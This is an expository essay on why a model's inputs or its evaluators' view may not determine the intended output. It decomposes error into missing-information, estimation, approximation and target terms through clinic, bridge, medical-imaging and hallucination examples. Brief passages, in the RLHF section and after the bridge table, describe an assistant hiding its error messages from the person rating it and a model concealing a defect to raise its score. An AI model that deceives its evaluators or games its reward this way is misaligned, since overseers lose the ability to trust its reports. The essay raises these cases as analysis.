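# Intended outputs that a model's inputs do not determine

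## What it means for inputs to determine an output

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a patient's record or a user's question, and returns an output, such as a prescription or an answer. During training, engineers adjust the numbers until the outputs closely match a large set of examples or score highly with a grader. A trained model can go wrong because the right output depends on a fact that the input does not contain, although people usually look at the amount of data, the size of the model or the choice of what to reward. For example, a program translating "Are you ready?" into French must choose between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*, and the right choice depends on who is talking to whom. If the program receives only those three words, more training in French will not determine which is right.

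The fact can also be missing from what the grader sees. A model may then have all the information it needs and still learn the wrong behaviour in training, because the grader could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Five quantities and a gap

Suppose a clinic uses a model to suggest prescriptions. Five quantities are enough to describe what can go missing.

- The state, S, is everything about the world on which the right output depends, whether or not anyone observes it. At the clinic it includes the patient's illness, history and allergies, even an allergy that nobody wrote down.
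- The intended function, g, gives the output that people want in each state, so g(S) is the right prescription for this patient.
- The model's input, X, is the part of the state that the model receives when it must answer or act. Here it is the patient's record.
- The evaluator's view, V, is the part of the state that lies behind the labels, ratings or rewards. A doctor who examined the patient has a wide view. A reviewer who only skims the file has a narrow one.
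- The training target, Y, is the label, rating or reward that the model learns to match or maximise.

Nobody can train a model on g(S) directly. Engineers train on Y, which evaluators produce from V, and hope that Y is a good enough proxy for the goal, g(S). The gap between proxy and goal is how far the model still falls short of g(S) after training on Y. One familiar explanation for such a gap is that the sample of examples was too small, so the model learned accidents of the sample. Another is that the target was misspecified, so training rewarded something other than what people wanted. Missing information may be a third explanation, though it could turn out to be a case of one of the first two.

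### The test

The input determines the output only if no two possible states share the same input and call for different outputs. One counterexample is enough to fail the test: two patients with the same record who need different drugs. ("Possible" here means having some real chance of occurring. A pair of states that never turns up costs nothing on average.)

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call people "observationally identical" when they have the same values on every feature that a prediction may use. Their 2023 working paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, states almost the same test as the one above: the error that no procedure can remove is zero if each feature value maps to one outcome value, and above zero if some feature value maps to several.

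If the input passes the test, the intended output can be written as a function of the input. For a finite list of inputs, this function is a table that pairs each input with the one output that every possible state behind it requires. The Doob–Dynkin lemma extends this to continuous quantities, which no table could list. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) explains the lemma as saying that if one variable uses no more information than another, the first is a function of the second. The converse also holds, because a function of X can't contain information that X lacks.

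Inputs can determine an output that is still hard to compute. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them on an ordinary computer. When inputs determine an output, some function maps one to the other, but that function may not be simple, and a finite number of examples may not reveal it. So a model that fails on a hard but determined problem may well improve with greater size or more data.

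An input can determine a fact without mentioning it explicitly. If a patient's record lists a medicine that only allergic patients take, the record determines the allergy even though the word "allergy" doesn't appear. A fact is undetermined only when nothing in the input establishes it.

The last is the choice of g. If the clinic accepts "ask the patient about allergies first" as the right output for everyone with a given record, the input determines an acceptable output but still doesn't determine the drug.

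### Thirty patients in a hundred

Now suppose the clinic's patients all have identical records. Drug A is right for 70% of them. The other 30% have an unrecorded allergy and need drug B.

Any rule that works from the record has to treat these patients alike, because their records are identical. Giving everyone A is wrong for 30% of them, and giving everyone B is wrong for 70%. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rule that gives A with probability p is wrong for a share 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) of the patients, which is smallest at p = 1. Prescribing A seven times in ten, to match the proportions, is wrong for 42%. The lowest possible error is therefore 30%. A lookup table with a single row can achieve it, and a network with a trillion parameters can't do better, because it receives the same record.

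The best rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose that giving A to an allergic patient is ten times as bad as giving B to someone who could have taken A. Prescribing A to everyone then does 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm per patient on average, while prescribing B to everyone does 0.7. The sensible rule is therefore to give everyone B, even though A would have been right for 70% of the patients. The remaining 0.7 units of harm come from the missing fact, since there would be none if the allergy were on record.

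Partial information reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. If half of the allergic patients, and no other patients, have a note about an adrenaline pen in their file, the rule can give B to those with the note and A to the rest. The error rate then falls from 30% to 15%, and it cannot fall further unless someone records more information.

### What training does with a missing fact

To score a model's mistakes, engineers pick a loss function, which assigns a number to each pair of a prediction and a target. They then search for the model with the smallest average loss on the examples they have. They care about the average loss over all future cases, but the examples are only a sample of those.

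The resulting model can fall short of the best possible prediction for two standard reasons. Estimation error arises when a model learned from a finite sample fits those examples better than it fits the population. Approximation error arises when the model class, the set of functions the architecture can express, contains no function close enough to the best prediction of the target. *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (Giordano, 2023) describes the usual tradeoff, in which a richer class tends to have a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error.

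Both errors are measured from a floor. For classification mistakes the floor is the Bayes error, which Giordano defines as the lowest error over all measurable classifiers, that is, over practically every rule that anyone could write down, with no limit on size or computing power. With two possible outputs it has a simple form. Let η(x) be the share of cases with input x for which the first output is right. The best rule picks the more common output at each x, errs on the smaller share, and so

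Bayes error = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))],

where E stands for the average over all cases. At the clinic η is 0.7 for everybody and the formula gives 0.3. It gives zero exactly when η is always 0 or 1, which is the determination test again.

For numerical outputs, engineers often use squared loss, the square of the difference between prediction and target. The best prediction of the intended output is then the conditional expectation E[g | X], the average of g(S) over the states that share the input. This is always a function of the input, even when g(S) isn't. *Latent Process Generator Matching* (2026) derives this from the Doob–Dynkin lemma, and *Optimal Learning from the Doob-Dynkin lemma* (2018) proves a version of the lemma for conditional expectations. The lowest possible expected loss is the average variance of g(S) among cases with the same input.

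Suppose 30% of patients are allergic to a drug and need 10 mg of a substitute, the rest need none, and the records don't show who is allergic. The prediction that minimizes expected squared loss is the average, 3 mg, which is the wrong dose for every patient. A model that predicts 3 mg has still learned everything it could from the records.

However flexible a neural network is, its error cannot fall below the floor, because the floor is the error of the best function of X and the network computes a function of X. *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026) restates the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. So if the best predictor is continuous, the approximation error, which is the gap between the network and that predictor, vanishes as the network grows.

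Error is irreducible only relative to a given input and a stated output. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) notes that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting the direction of a stock price from past returns, but dismal for predicting the movement of the Earth from the masses and positions of the sun and planets. Those masses and positions nearly determine the Earth's movement, while past returns leave the stock's direction mostly undetermined. The paper recommends looking for better models while error is well above the irreducible level, and for new features once it is close.

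It is hard to tell from the error alone which of these situations applies. In the case Lundberg and colleagues studied, hundreds of researchers had tried to predict children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 features collected between birth and age 9. The best entry reached an R² of 0.19 on new cases, where zero means guessing the average and one means perfect prediction. Interviews with 40 of the families turned up facts that no feature contained. One boy, called Charles in the study, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because in that one term he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that. However, the researchers had only 2,121 children to train on, far fewer than the number of features, so part of the shortfall was probably learning error. The interviews establish that the lowest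 error possible with these features was above zero, but estimating how far above requires other methods.

### Training on human comparisons

Many outputs that people want from a language model have no label to match. There is no single correct summary of a report. The common answer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in detail. People see a prompt x and two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that the scores account for the choices. The link between scores and choices is a logistic curve:

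P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, people are expected to choose each half the time. A lead of one point means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score does not change these probabilities. The reward model's loss on each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. In the last step, the language model generates answers and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the language model to favour answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. InstructGPT, an early and influential example, used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for this last step. Developers have since added many other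 stages, including rewards from automatic checks of mathematical answers, but they still use human preferences.

In the clinic example's terms, the scores are Y, and the people who give them see V. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, review an encouraging result for the case where V is the whole state. If people choose according to the logistic curve, their choices over unlimited comparisons determine the true value of every course of events up to a constant, because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value. That is enough to determine the best behaviour.

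If V is only part of the state, people can compare only what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues keep the logistic curve but replace the true value in it with the value that the evaluator expects given what she observed. They grant that real people don't choose this neatly and regard the assumption as optimistic. J is the average true value that a model's behaviour achieves, and J_obs is the average value that the behaviour appears to have to the evaluator. When each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects for J_obs, the proxy, rather than J, the goal, so more comparisons from the same evaluators won't close the gap between them.

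### Who lacks the fact

The clinic can go wrong in three ways. In each, the simplest rule training can produce, "give everyone A", fails the same 30% of patients.

Suppose first that only the model lacks the fact. The doctors who supplied the labels had examined their patients and knew about the allergies, so Y equals g(S), but the records omit the allergies. The model's error on the labels stops falling at 30%. Engineers can at least see this, although they may attribute it to too little data or too small a network. Something similar can happen in RLHF. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work by Siththaranjan and others on learning algorithms that lack relevant information, such as which rater made which choice.

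In other cases, only the evaluator lacks the necessary information. Suppose the model receives a blood test that reveals the allergy, while the reviewer reads a summary without the test and marks A as correct for everyone. The input X determines the intended output g(S), but a model that prescribes B to allergic patients loses marks, while one that ignores the test and always prescribes A gets a perfect score. The training curve does not show this problem because it measures error against the reviewer's labels, Y. Lang and colleagues analyse such a case, in which an assistant that installs software can hide its error messages from the user who rates it.

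Finally, the model's input and the labels may both lack the information about which patients need B. The reviewer marks A as correct, nothing in the record suggests otherwise, and the model reaches zero error on its labels. Fixing only one of the two doesn't help. Adding the blood test to the model's input leaves labels that mark A as correct for everyone, and correcting the labels leaves a model that can't tell which patients need B.

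## Splitting the shortfall into its sources

The clinic can fail the same 30% of its patients in three different ways, so we can't tell from the size of an error who lacks the fact. It helps to divide the error into parts with different causes. The division is cleanest for squared loss, so suppose the intended output g(S) is a number, such as a dose, and the model outputs a number f(X).

### The part that the model cannot affect

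Take all the cases that share one input. The model gives them the same output, although their right outputs may differ. The average of those right outputs is E[g | X], the best prediction that the input allows. On any one case, the model misses by

f(X) − g(S) = (f(X) − E[g | X]) + (E[g | X] − g(S)).

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus a cross term, which is twice their product. The cross term averages zero. Among cases with the same input, f(X) − E[g | X] is a constant. E[g | X] − g(S) varies from case to case, but it averages zero, because E[g | X] is the average of g(S) over exactly these cases. A constant times something that averages zero also averages zero. This holds for every input, so

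E[(f(X) − g(S))²] = E[Var(g | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[g | X])²].

Var(g | X) is the variance of the right output g among cases that share an input X. Its average over inputs, E[Var(g | X)], is the missing-information error. The model's output f appears only in the other term.

In the dosing example, where 30% of patients need 10 mg and the rest need none, the average is 3 mg and the variance is 0.3 × 7² + 0.7 × 3² = 21. A model that outputs 3 mg has an expected squared error of 21. A model that outputs 5 mg has an error of 25, and the extra 4 is the square of its 2 mg distance from the average. A model that outputs 0 mg has an error of 30, which is 21 plus 3².

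Lundberg and colleagues derive the same identity in an appendix. Their f comes from a training sample, and the cross term vanishes only because the new case is independent of that sample. The floor of 21 therefore applies only to new cases, and a network can score below it on the training examples. If two patients' records differ in some irrelevant detail, the network can memorise 10 mg for one and 0 mg for the other.

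Cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that output probabilities, splits in a similar way. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, write it as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and the entropy of the true probabilities, which is constant for a given task. At the clinic, where drug A is right for 70% of identical records, the entropy is about 0.61, so no model that works from those records can have a lower loss. A model that gives A a probability of 70% reaches this minimum, while one that gives it 50% has a loss of about 0.69.

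### Three ways to miss the best prediction

The remaining term measures how far the model's output is from E[g | X]. Let f* be the function in the model class that has the lowest expected squared error on the training target Y. The distance f(X) − E[g | X] is then the sum of three differences:

- estimation error, f(X) − f*(X);
- approximation error, f*(X) − E[Y | X];
- target error, E[Y | X] − E[g | X], which arises because engineers trained the model on Y when they wanted g(S).

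More examples shrink estimation error, and a richer class shrinks approximation error. Target error remains even with unlimited data and capacity. It is close to what *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) calls the alignment problem, the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning.

Other authors name these parts differently, and some of their terms conflict with the ones used here. Lundberg and colleagues combine estimation and approximation error into "learning error". They have no target error because they scored predictions against the same self-reported grades that the researchers had trained on. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about what is here called estimation error, and "model uncertainty" for doubt about approximation error. Fudenberg and colleagues call a model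 class misspecified when it omits the best rule, which is a case of approximation error rather than a badly chosen target.

Missing-information error adds to the rest, but these three differences can offset or reinforce each other because their cross terms don't generally vanish. Suppose that for some input the best dose is 10 mg, the reviewers' labels average 12 mg, and a crude model class's best fit to those labels is 10.5 mg. Target error is +2 mg and approximation error is −1.5 mg, so the model ends up 0.5 mg from the best dose, for a squared error of 0.25. If engineers replace it with a flexible network that learns 12 mg, the squared error rises to 4. If the crude model had instead erred upwards by 1.5 mg, the two errors would have added up to 3.5 mg, for a squared error of 12.25.

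Mulgund and Pabbaraju study this kind of offsetting in a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels. They ask when the student ends up better than its teacher, and extend an answer that Charikar and others gave for squared loss to a wider family of losses. The student beats the teacher by at least the "misfit", which is how much the trained student still disagrees with the teacher's labels. The teacher's mistakes are target error, and the misfit is approximation error. The student gains only when its class can't express some of the teacher's mistakes, because it then can't copy them.

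The proof assumes that the class contains the intended function, so the input must determine the output and missing-information error is zero. It also assumes that the class is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the class is also in it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju concede that most practical classes are not convex. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) finds a similar link between misfit and gain without projecting the teacher onto a convex class.

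An engineer therefore can't decide which of the three sources to fix first by measuring each one separately. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) splits a reward model's error into bias, variance and covariance terms, and cautions against using any single term as a measure of alignment quality.

### An evaluator who reports her best guess

So far Y could be anything. Now suppose the evaluator wants exactly what the engineers want and reports her best guess from what she can see, so that Y = E[g | V].

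If she sees everything the model receives, target error is zero, even if she also sees facts that the model lacks. The reason is the same as for school grades. Averaging the class averages, weighted by class size, gives the same number as averaging all the pupils directly. Averaging the evaluator's guesses over all cases with the same input likewise gives the average of g(S) over those cases:

E[Y | X] = E[E[g | V] | X] = E[g | X].

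Doctors who know about the allergies will label some patients 10 mg and others 0 mg. Their labels average 3 mg across patients with identical records, which is the best prediction from the record.

The result is less happy if the model receives everything the evaluator sees and more besides. Her best guess is then a function of the model's input, so a model with unlimited data and capacity reproduces it exactly and ends with an expected squared error of E[Var(g | V)]. This is the evaluator's own error. It splits into

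E[Var(g | V)] = E[Var(g | X)] + E[(E[g | X] − E[g | V])²],

which is missing-information error plus the mean square of target error. Target error here measures how much the best prediction from the model's input varies among cases that look the same to the evaluator. Suppose the model receives a blood test that reveals the allergy, while a reviewer without the test labels everyone 3 mg. The missing-information error is zero, because the blood test determines the dose. The model still outputs 3 mg for everyone, and its error is 21, all of it target error.

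Both results assume that the evaluator's probabilities match the real frequencies. Lang and colleagues instead let their evaluator's belief about the state be any probability distribution. An evaluator with mistaken beliefs can create target error even when she sees everything the model receives.

### A bridge with three facts

The evaluator and the model may each see something that the other does not, and then neither result applies. An example with three facts is small enough to work out by hand. Let a bridge's safety be

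g = A + B + C,

where A is its visible condition, B is a strain log from sensors on the deck, and C is the state of an internal joint that may have a crack. Each is +1 if good and −1 if bad, with equal chance, and they are independent. The model receives A and B. The evaluator, an inspector, sees only A. Nobody measures C.

The inspector's best guess is A, because B and C average zero. The model learns to output A. It also receives the strain log, but the labels don't vary with the log, so the best prediction of the labels ignores it. Among bridges in good visible condition, the true safety is 3, 1, 1 or −1, equally often. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so its squared errors are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2. The average is also 2 for bridges in bad visible condition. One unit of this error comes from B and one from C.

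The table shows the effect of various changes to the starting point, assuming the model always learns everything that can be learned from its labels. The "error on labels" is the error engineers would see on the training curve. The target error column gives the mean squared error.

| Change | Labels | Model's final output | Error on labels | Missing-information error | Target error | Total error |
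|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| More capacity or more examples | A | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C to the model alone | A | A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C to the evaluator alone | A + C | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B to the evaluator | A + B | A + B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C to the evaluator | A + B + C | A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C to both | A + C | A + C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to both | A + B + C | A + B + C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
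| B taken away from the model | A | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On these bridges, a fact lowers the total error only if both the model and the inspector have it. Giving the crack scan to the model alone removes all the missing-information error but adds the same amount of target error, so the total stays at 2. Giving it to the inspector alone makes the labels more accurate, but the model can't predict what the scan adds to them, so its error on the labels rises from 0 to 1 while its true error stays the same. An engineer who watched only the training curve would think the better labels had made the model worse.

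A model with zero error on the labels can have a true error of 0, 1 or 2. Error on the labels reveals a fact the model lacks only if the labels vary with that fact.

Two variations show how much the pattern depends on the assumptions. In the first, the inspector sees both A and B but believes that three in four joints are sound when only half are, so she adds 0.5 to every label. The model copies the added 0.5, which raises its error from 1 to 1.25.

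Suppose instead that, at the starting point, B and C are correlated, so that the joint and the strain log agree on three bridges in four. The starting error is then 3, because B and C tend to move g in the same direction. If only the inspector is then shown C, her best guess becomes A + 1.5C, since the joint is also evidence about the log. The model doesn't receive C, but C is correlated with B, so the labels now vary with the strain log. The model learns to output A + 0.75B, and its error falls to about 1.3. A fact that only the evaluator sees can thus help if the model receives something related to it. The model still underuses the log, since the best prediction from its input would be A + 1.5B.

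The bridge model only reports a number. A model that could also paint over a crack would have other ways to raise its score.

### Finding out who lacks the fact

The table assumes that someone knows g. In practice, engineers need to establish the right output for at least a sample of new cases, for example by load-testing some bridges. They can then compare the model's output, the label and the right output.

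1. Look for a pattern in Y − f(X), the part of the labels that the model misses. If it varies with something in the input, the model hasn't learned all that its labels could teach it, and the cause is estimation or approximation error. On the bridges Y − f(X) is always zero, so neither more examples nor a larger network will help.
2. Look for a pattern in g(S) − f(X), the part of the right output that the model misses. If it varies with something in the input but Y − f(X) does not, the cause is target error. On the bridges this difference is B + C. It averages +1 when the strain log is good and −1 when it is bad, so the model receives the log and fails to use it, and the labels are to blame.
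3. Find cases that have the same input but different right outputs. The model lacks whatever distinguishes them. If their labels differ in step with the right outputs, the evaluator has the fact. If their labels are the same, she lacks it too, or doesn't use it. Two bridges with the same A and B but different joints get the same label, so neither the model nor the inspector has taken the crack into account.

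Most real datasets contain few cases with exactly the same input, so step 3 usually needs near matches or a statistical estimate.

One way to test whether a missing fact matters is to add it to the model's input, retrain on the existing labels and see whether the error falls. This test is reliable only when the labels already reflect that fact. In the bridge example they don't, so adding the crack scan leaves the error at 2, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that cracks don't matter. If she retrained on the load-test results instead, the error would be 1 without the scan and 0 with it.

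### The case for and against a third source

Missing information might deserve a place beside small samples and wrong targets, or it might be one of them under another name.

The algebra supports giving the crack a separate place. As long as the input is A and B, the crack adds exactly one unit of error whatever the model does. The total error is 3 for a model that always outputs 0, 2 for one that outputs A, and 1 for one that outputs A + B. Subtracting the mean squared distance from A + B, which is 2, 1 and 0 respectively, leaves one unit each time. Estimation, approximation and target error don't separate as cleanly.

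Irreducible error also depends only on the task. According to Lundberg and colleagues, it depends on the choice of outcome and the choice of features, but not on the number of training cases or the learning method. All four affect learning error. Fudenberg and colleagues likewise define irreducible error as the error of the ideal rule for a given set of features, a definition that doesn't depend on the model class.

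Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reply to Lundberg and colleagues that claims about irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets". They would reserve "irreducible" for randomness that would remain even if researchers had measured everything perfectly. By that standard the bridges have no irreducible error, because A, B and C determine g. An ultrasound scanner would make it possible to include the crack as an input.

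Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate a related point with two classes of points that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate completely when plotted on two. They conclude that reducible and irreducible uncertainty only make sense relative to a setting, which includes the choice of inputs.

Both sides would compute one unit for the crack with inputs A and B, and zero with the scan added, but they differ over what to treat as given. An engineer can remove that unit by buying a scanner, but not if they must work with existing records. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that changing the task can reduce irreducible error, and adding a sensor changes the task. Yan and Rahal worry that the word "irreducible" will lead readers to give up on better measurement. Their objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't show that the quantity is the same as estimation error.

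The most practical argument for a third source is that it needs its own remedy. Fudenberg and colleagues recommend new features when better models would improve predictions only a little. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier calibration, makes the same distinction. More samples reduce uncertainty about the best predictor, while more features per sample reduce the uncertainty that would remain even if that predictor were known.

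However, new features can make the best predictor harder to learn. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that their 12,942 features, even if each had only two values, would allow 2^12,942 combinations, more than the number of people who have ever lived. New features can also make some individual cases less certain, even when they reduce uncertainty on average. *JUCAL* gives the example of a property that looks almost certain not to sell. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue moves the chance of a sale towards one half.

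The remedy argument holds only in part for the bridges. When the inspector already sees everything, giving the model C reduces the error from 1 to 0, as the argument predicts. From the starting point, giving the model C leaves the total error at 2. This removes the missing-information error, but the labels don't reflect cracks, so training doesn't teach the model to use the scan. The remedy is distinct from the others, but it may not reduce the total error without them.

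One objection to counting a third source is that the best decision on the available information shows no sign of a wrong goal. When the inspector has all three facts, the model ends at A + B, as it would if engineers could train it directly on g with the same inputs. No one could tell from its outputs that it was trained for something other than what people wanted. The unit from the crack is part of "the gap" if the term means a shortfall in results, because some bridges still get the wrong rating, but not if it means a difference in aims. The objection doesn't cover the unit from B at the starting point, where the model receives the strain log and ignores it, which a predictor trained on g would not do.

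Missing information can also count as a restriction on the choice of model. Any function of A and B is also a function of A, B and C that does not vary with C, so the model's input restricts it to a smaller class of functions of the state. The closest member of that class to g is E[g | X], and the mean squared distance between them is E[Var(g | X)]. Missing-information error is therefore an approximation error when the model is treated as a function of the whole state. For example, a linear model that received the crack scan but had its weight on C fixed at zero would reach the same minimum error of 1 as one that never received the scan.

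*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* models how brains consolidate memories, using simulations in which a "student" network learns from a "teacher". In these simulations, inputs that the student can't observe and structure that it can't represent both act like noise and lead to similar training dynamics.

In the bridge example, the two restrictions differ in whether more capacity removes them. Freeing the weight on C reduces the shortfall of the linear model that receives the scan from 1 to 0. The shortfall of the network that receives only A and B stays at 1 however large the network is. Both restrictions are real, but engineers lift the first by changing the model and the second by changing what is measured.

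Someone who accepts this could still say that choosing what to measure is part of specifying the problem. *Alignment via Generalization* treats the proxy as a loss function together with a data distribution, and notes that the choice of data alone can open a gap. If that choice includes what each example records, leaving out the crack scan is a misspecification like any other. This seems right where a scan was available and nobody ordered it, but it fits less well where no choice could have supplied the fact, as with events in the children's lives after the last survey from which Lundberg and colleagues drew features.

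A simpler objection, on the evaluator's side, is that labels that leave out something that matters are the wrong labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes how models learn proxy labels from existing datasets when people care about something broader, such as disease status, the toxicity of online comments or future job performance. It identifies five sources of bias in such labels. The accounting above is consistent with the objection, since it counts the whole loss from the unused strain log as target error.

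In the bridge example, target error depends on the model's inputs as well as the labels. The inspector's label is always A, but the target error is 0 if the model receives only A, 1 if it receives A and B, and 2 if it receives all three facts. The same target error can also have different causes. Suppose a second inspector sees all three facts but has instructions to grade only visible condition. Her labels are also A, so the target error is again 2 when the model receives all three. If the first inspector is shown the strain log, her labels become A + B and the error falls to 1. The second inspector already has the log, so her labels won't change until someone rewrites her instructions.

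The crack also makes the sources harder to count, because neither party has it. Yan and Rahal also split error into parts, including one for imperfect labels and one for imperfect features. Their formula measures the gain from better features with the labels unchanged, then the gain from better labels once the features are perfect. At the starting point, it gives better features no gain and better labels a gain of both units, whereas the accounting used here assigns one unit to missing information and one to the target.

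Both divisions add up to 2. They differ because the crack adds one unit of error until both parties have the fact, so whichever repair comes last is credited with removing that unit. An engineer who corrects the labels first and then installs scanners will attribute that unit to missing information. One who starts with the scanners will see no improvement until the labels change, and will attribute the whole error to a bad target.

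## Checking whether a fact is really missing from the input

The bridge example listed the facts that the model received. Engineers whose model is failing have only a suspicion, such as "the records don't show who is allergic", and it can mislead them in three ways. The input may contain the fact in a form that people can't see. The input may determine the right output, but the training data may be too sparse for the model to learn the connection. Or the fact may be missing only because of a choice about what to record and when.

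### Facts that people cannot see

Radiologists widely assume that a medical image doesn't reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by training neural networks to predict race from images alone. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a genetic one. Their three main chest x-ray collections, two public and one from Emory University, held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients.

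The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a racial group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Asian, Black and White patients, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection used in training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two collections. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

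The networks might have picked up a known trait that differs between groups, so the researchers checked how well such traits predict race without the image. Body-mass index reached an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65, while the networks that saw the images exceeded 0.95. The researchers also tested the networks with possible cues removed. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.95 among patients with no disease findings, and about 0.95 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density.

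Damaging the images hurt the networks' predictions surprisingly little. After one filter removed everything but fine texture, the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were looking at x-rays, yet networks trained on these images still predicted race well. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole, and they did better than guessing even when the images were shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. The team never found a region or feature that explained the result.

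However, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the training data had the same mix of diseases in each group. Disease may be a bigger cue than the separate tests suggest, or the balanced data may have been a poorer sample to learn from.

Later studies have looked for the cue, and several point to the way hospitals take images. One is *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) lists possible cues, such as the position of the collarbones and the mix of front and back views. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the predictions. In heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traces most of the signal to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Its networks could still predict race from images with the heart removed, and did worse on images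 that showed little besides the heart.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) offers the most direct challenge, using ultrasound videos of the heart from two hospital systems. A network trained at Stanford predicted sex at Cedars-Sinai with an AUC of 0.85, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers then varied the training data so that, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how strongly age or sex was correlated with race. A network can therefore appear to detect race when it is mostly detecting age or sex.

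This is a good reason to doubt that race has a distinctive look inside the body, but it matters less to the question of whether the input contains the fact. If race can be predicted from fat, camera angle or age in a hospital's images, then those images carry information about race. Which cue the model relies on matters when the model is used at another hospital, where the same cue may mean something else or be absent.

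A high AUC also does not mean that the image determines race. If the scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off still misclassifies about 9% of patients at an AUC of 0.97 and about 27% at an AUC of 0.81. Better networks might reduce these error rates, so the published figures are only a lower bound on how much the images reveal about race.

Deleting a column from a dataset doesn't guarantee that the fact is missing from the input. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone could make medical images "colorblind", because they couldn't find what to remove to hide a patient's race. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

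### Facts that the input determines but the data do not teach

A language model may invent a date when asked for the birthday of a little-known person. If only one person has the name in the question, that name determines the date, even though the model lacks the information in the ordinary sense. The input then passes the determination test, and the Bayes error is zero.

Nothing else about a name helps to predict the date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls such facts arbitrary. In its formal setup, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training data contain no false answers, though some examples answer "I don't know". Under these assumptions, learning a thousand birthdays does not help a model predict the next one.

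How often such a model errs depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose the data consist of ten statements of birthdays: four of Einstein's, two of Curie's, two of Darwin's, and one each for two obscure people. The singleton rate is 2/10, because the denominator counts all ten statements, not the five people.

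Singletons indicate how much the model has never seen. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, the chance that its subject appears nowhere in the other nine is 2/10, because only a singleton's subject would be missing from the rest. A new question from the same source should therefore concern an unseen person about 2/10 of the time. Kalai and colleagues credit this estimate to Alan Turing.

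For birthdays, where each question has 364 wrong answers, their theorem states that with probability at least 99%

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. An error here is a false date, and "I don't know" doesn't count as one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. The term is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

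With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model errs on at least 18% of questions. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem also shows that some efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the larger example.

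The theorem allows for models that don't invent birthdays. For example, a model could answer from a fixed list and otherwise say it doesn't know. It would never give a false date, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of the training text, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, and that developers could later grade answers in a way that rewards abstention.

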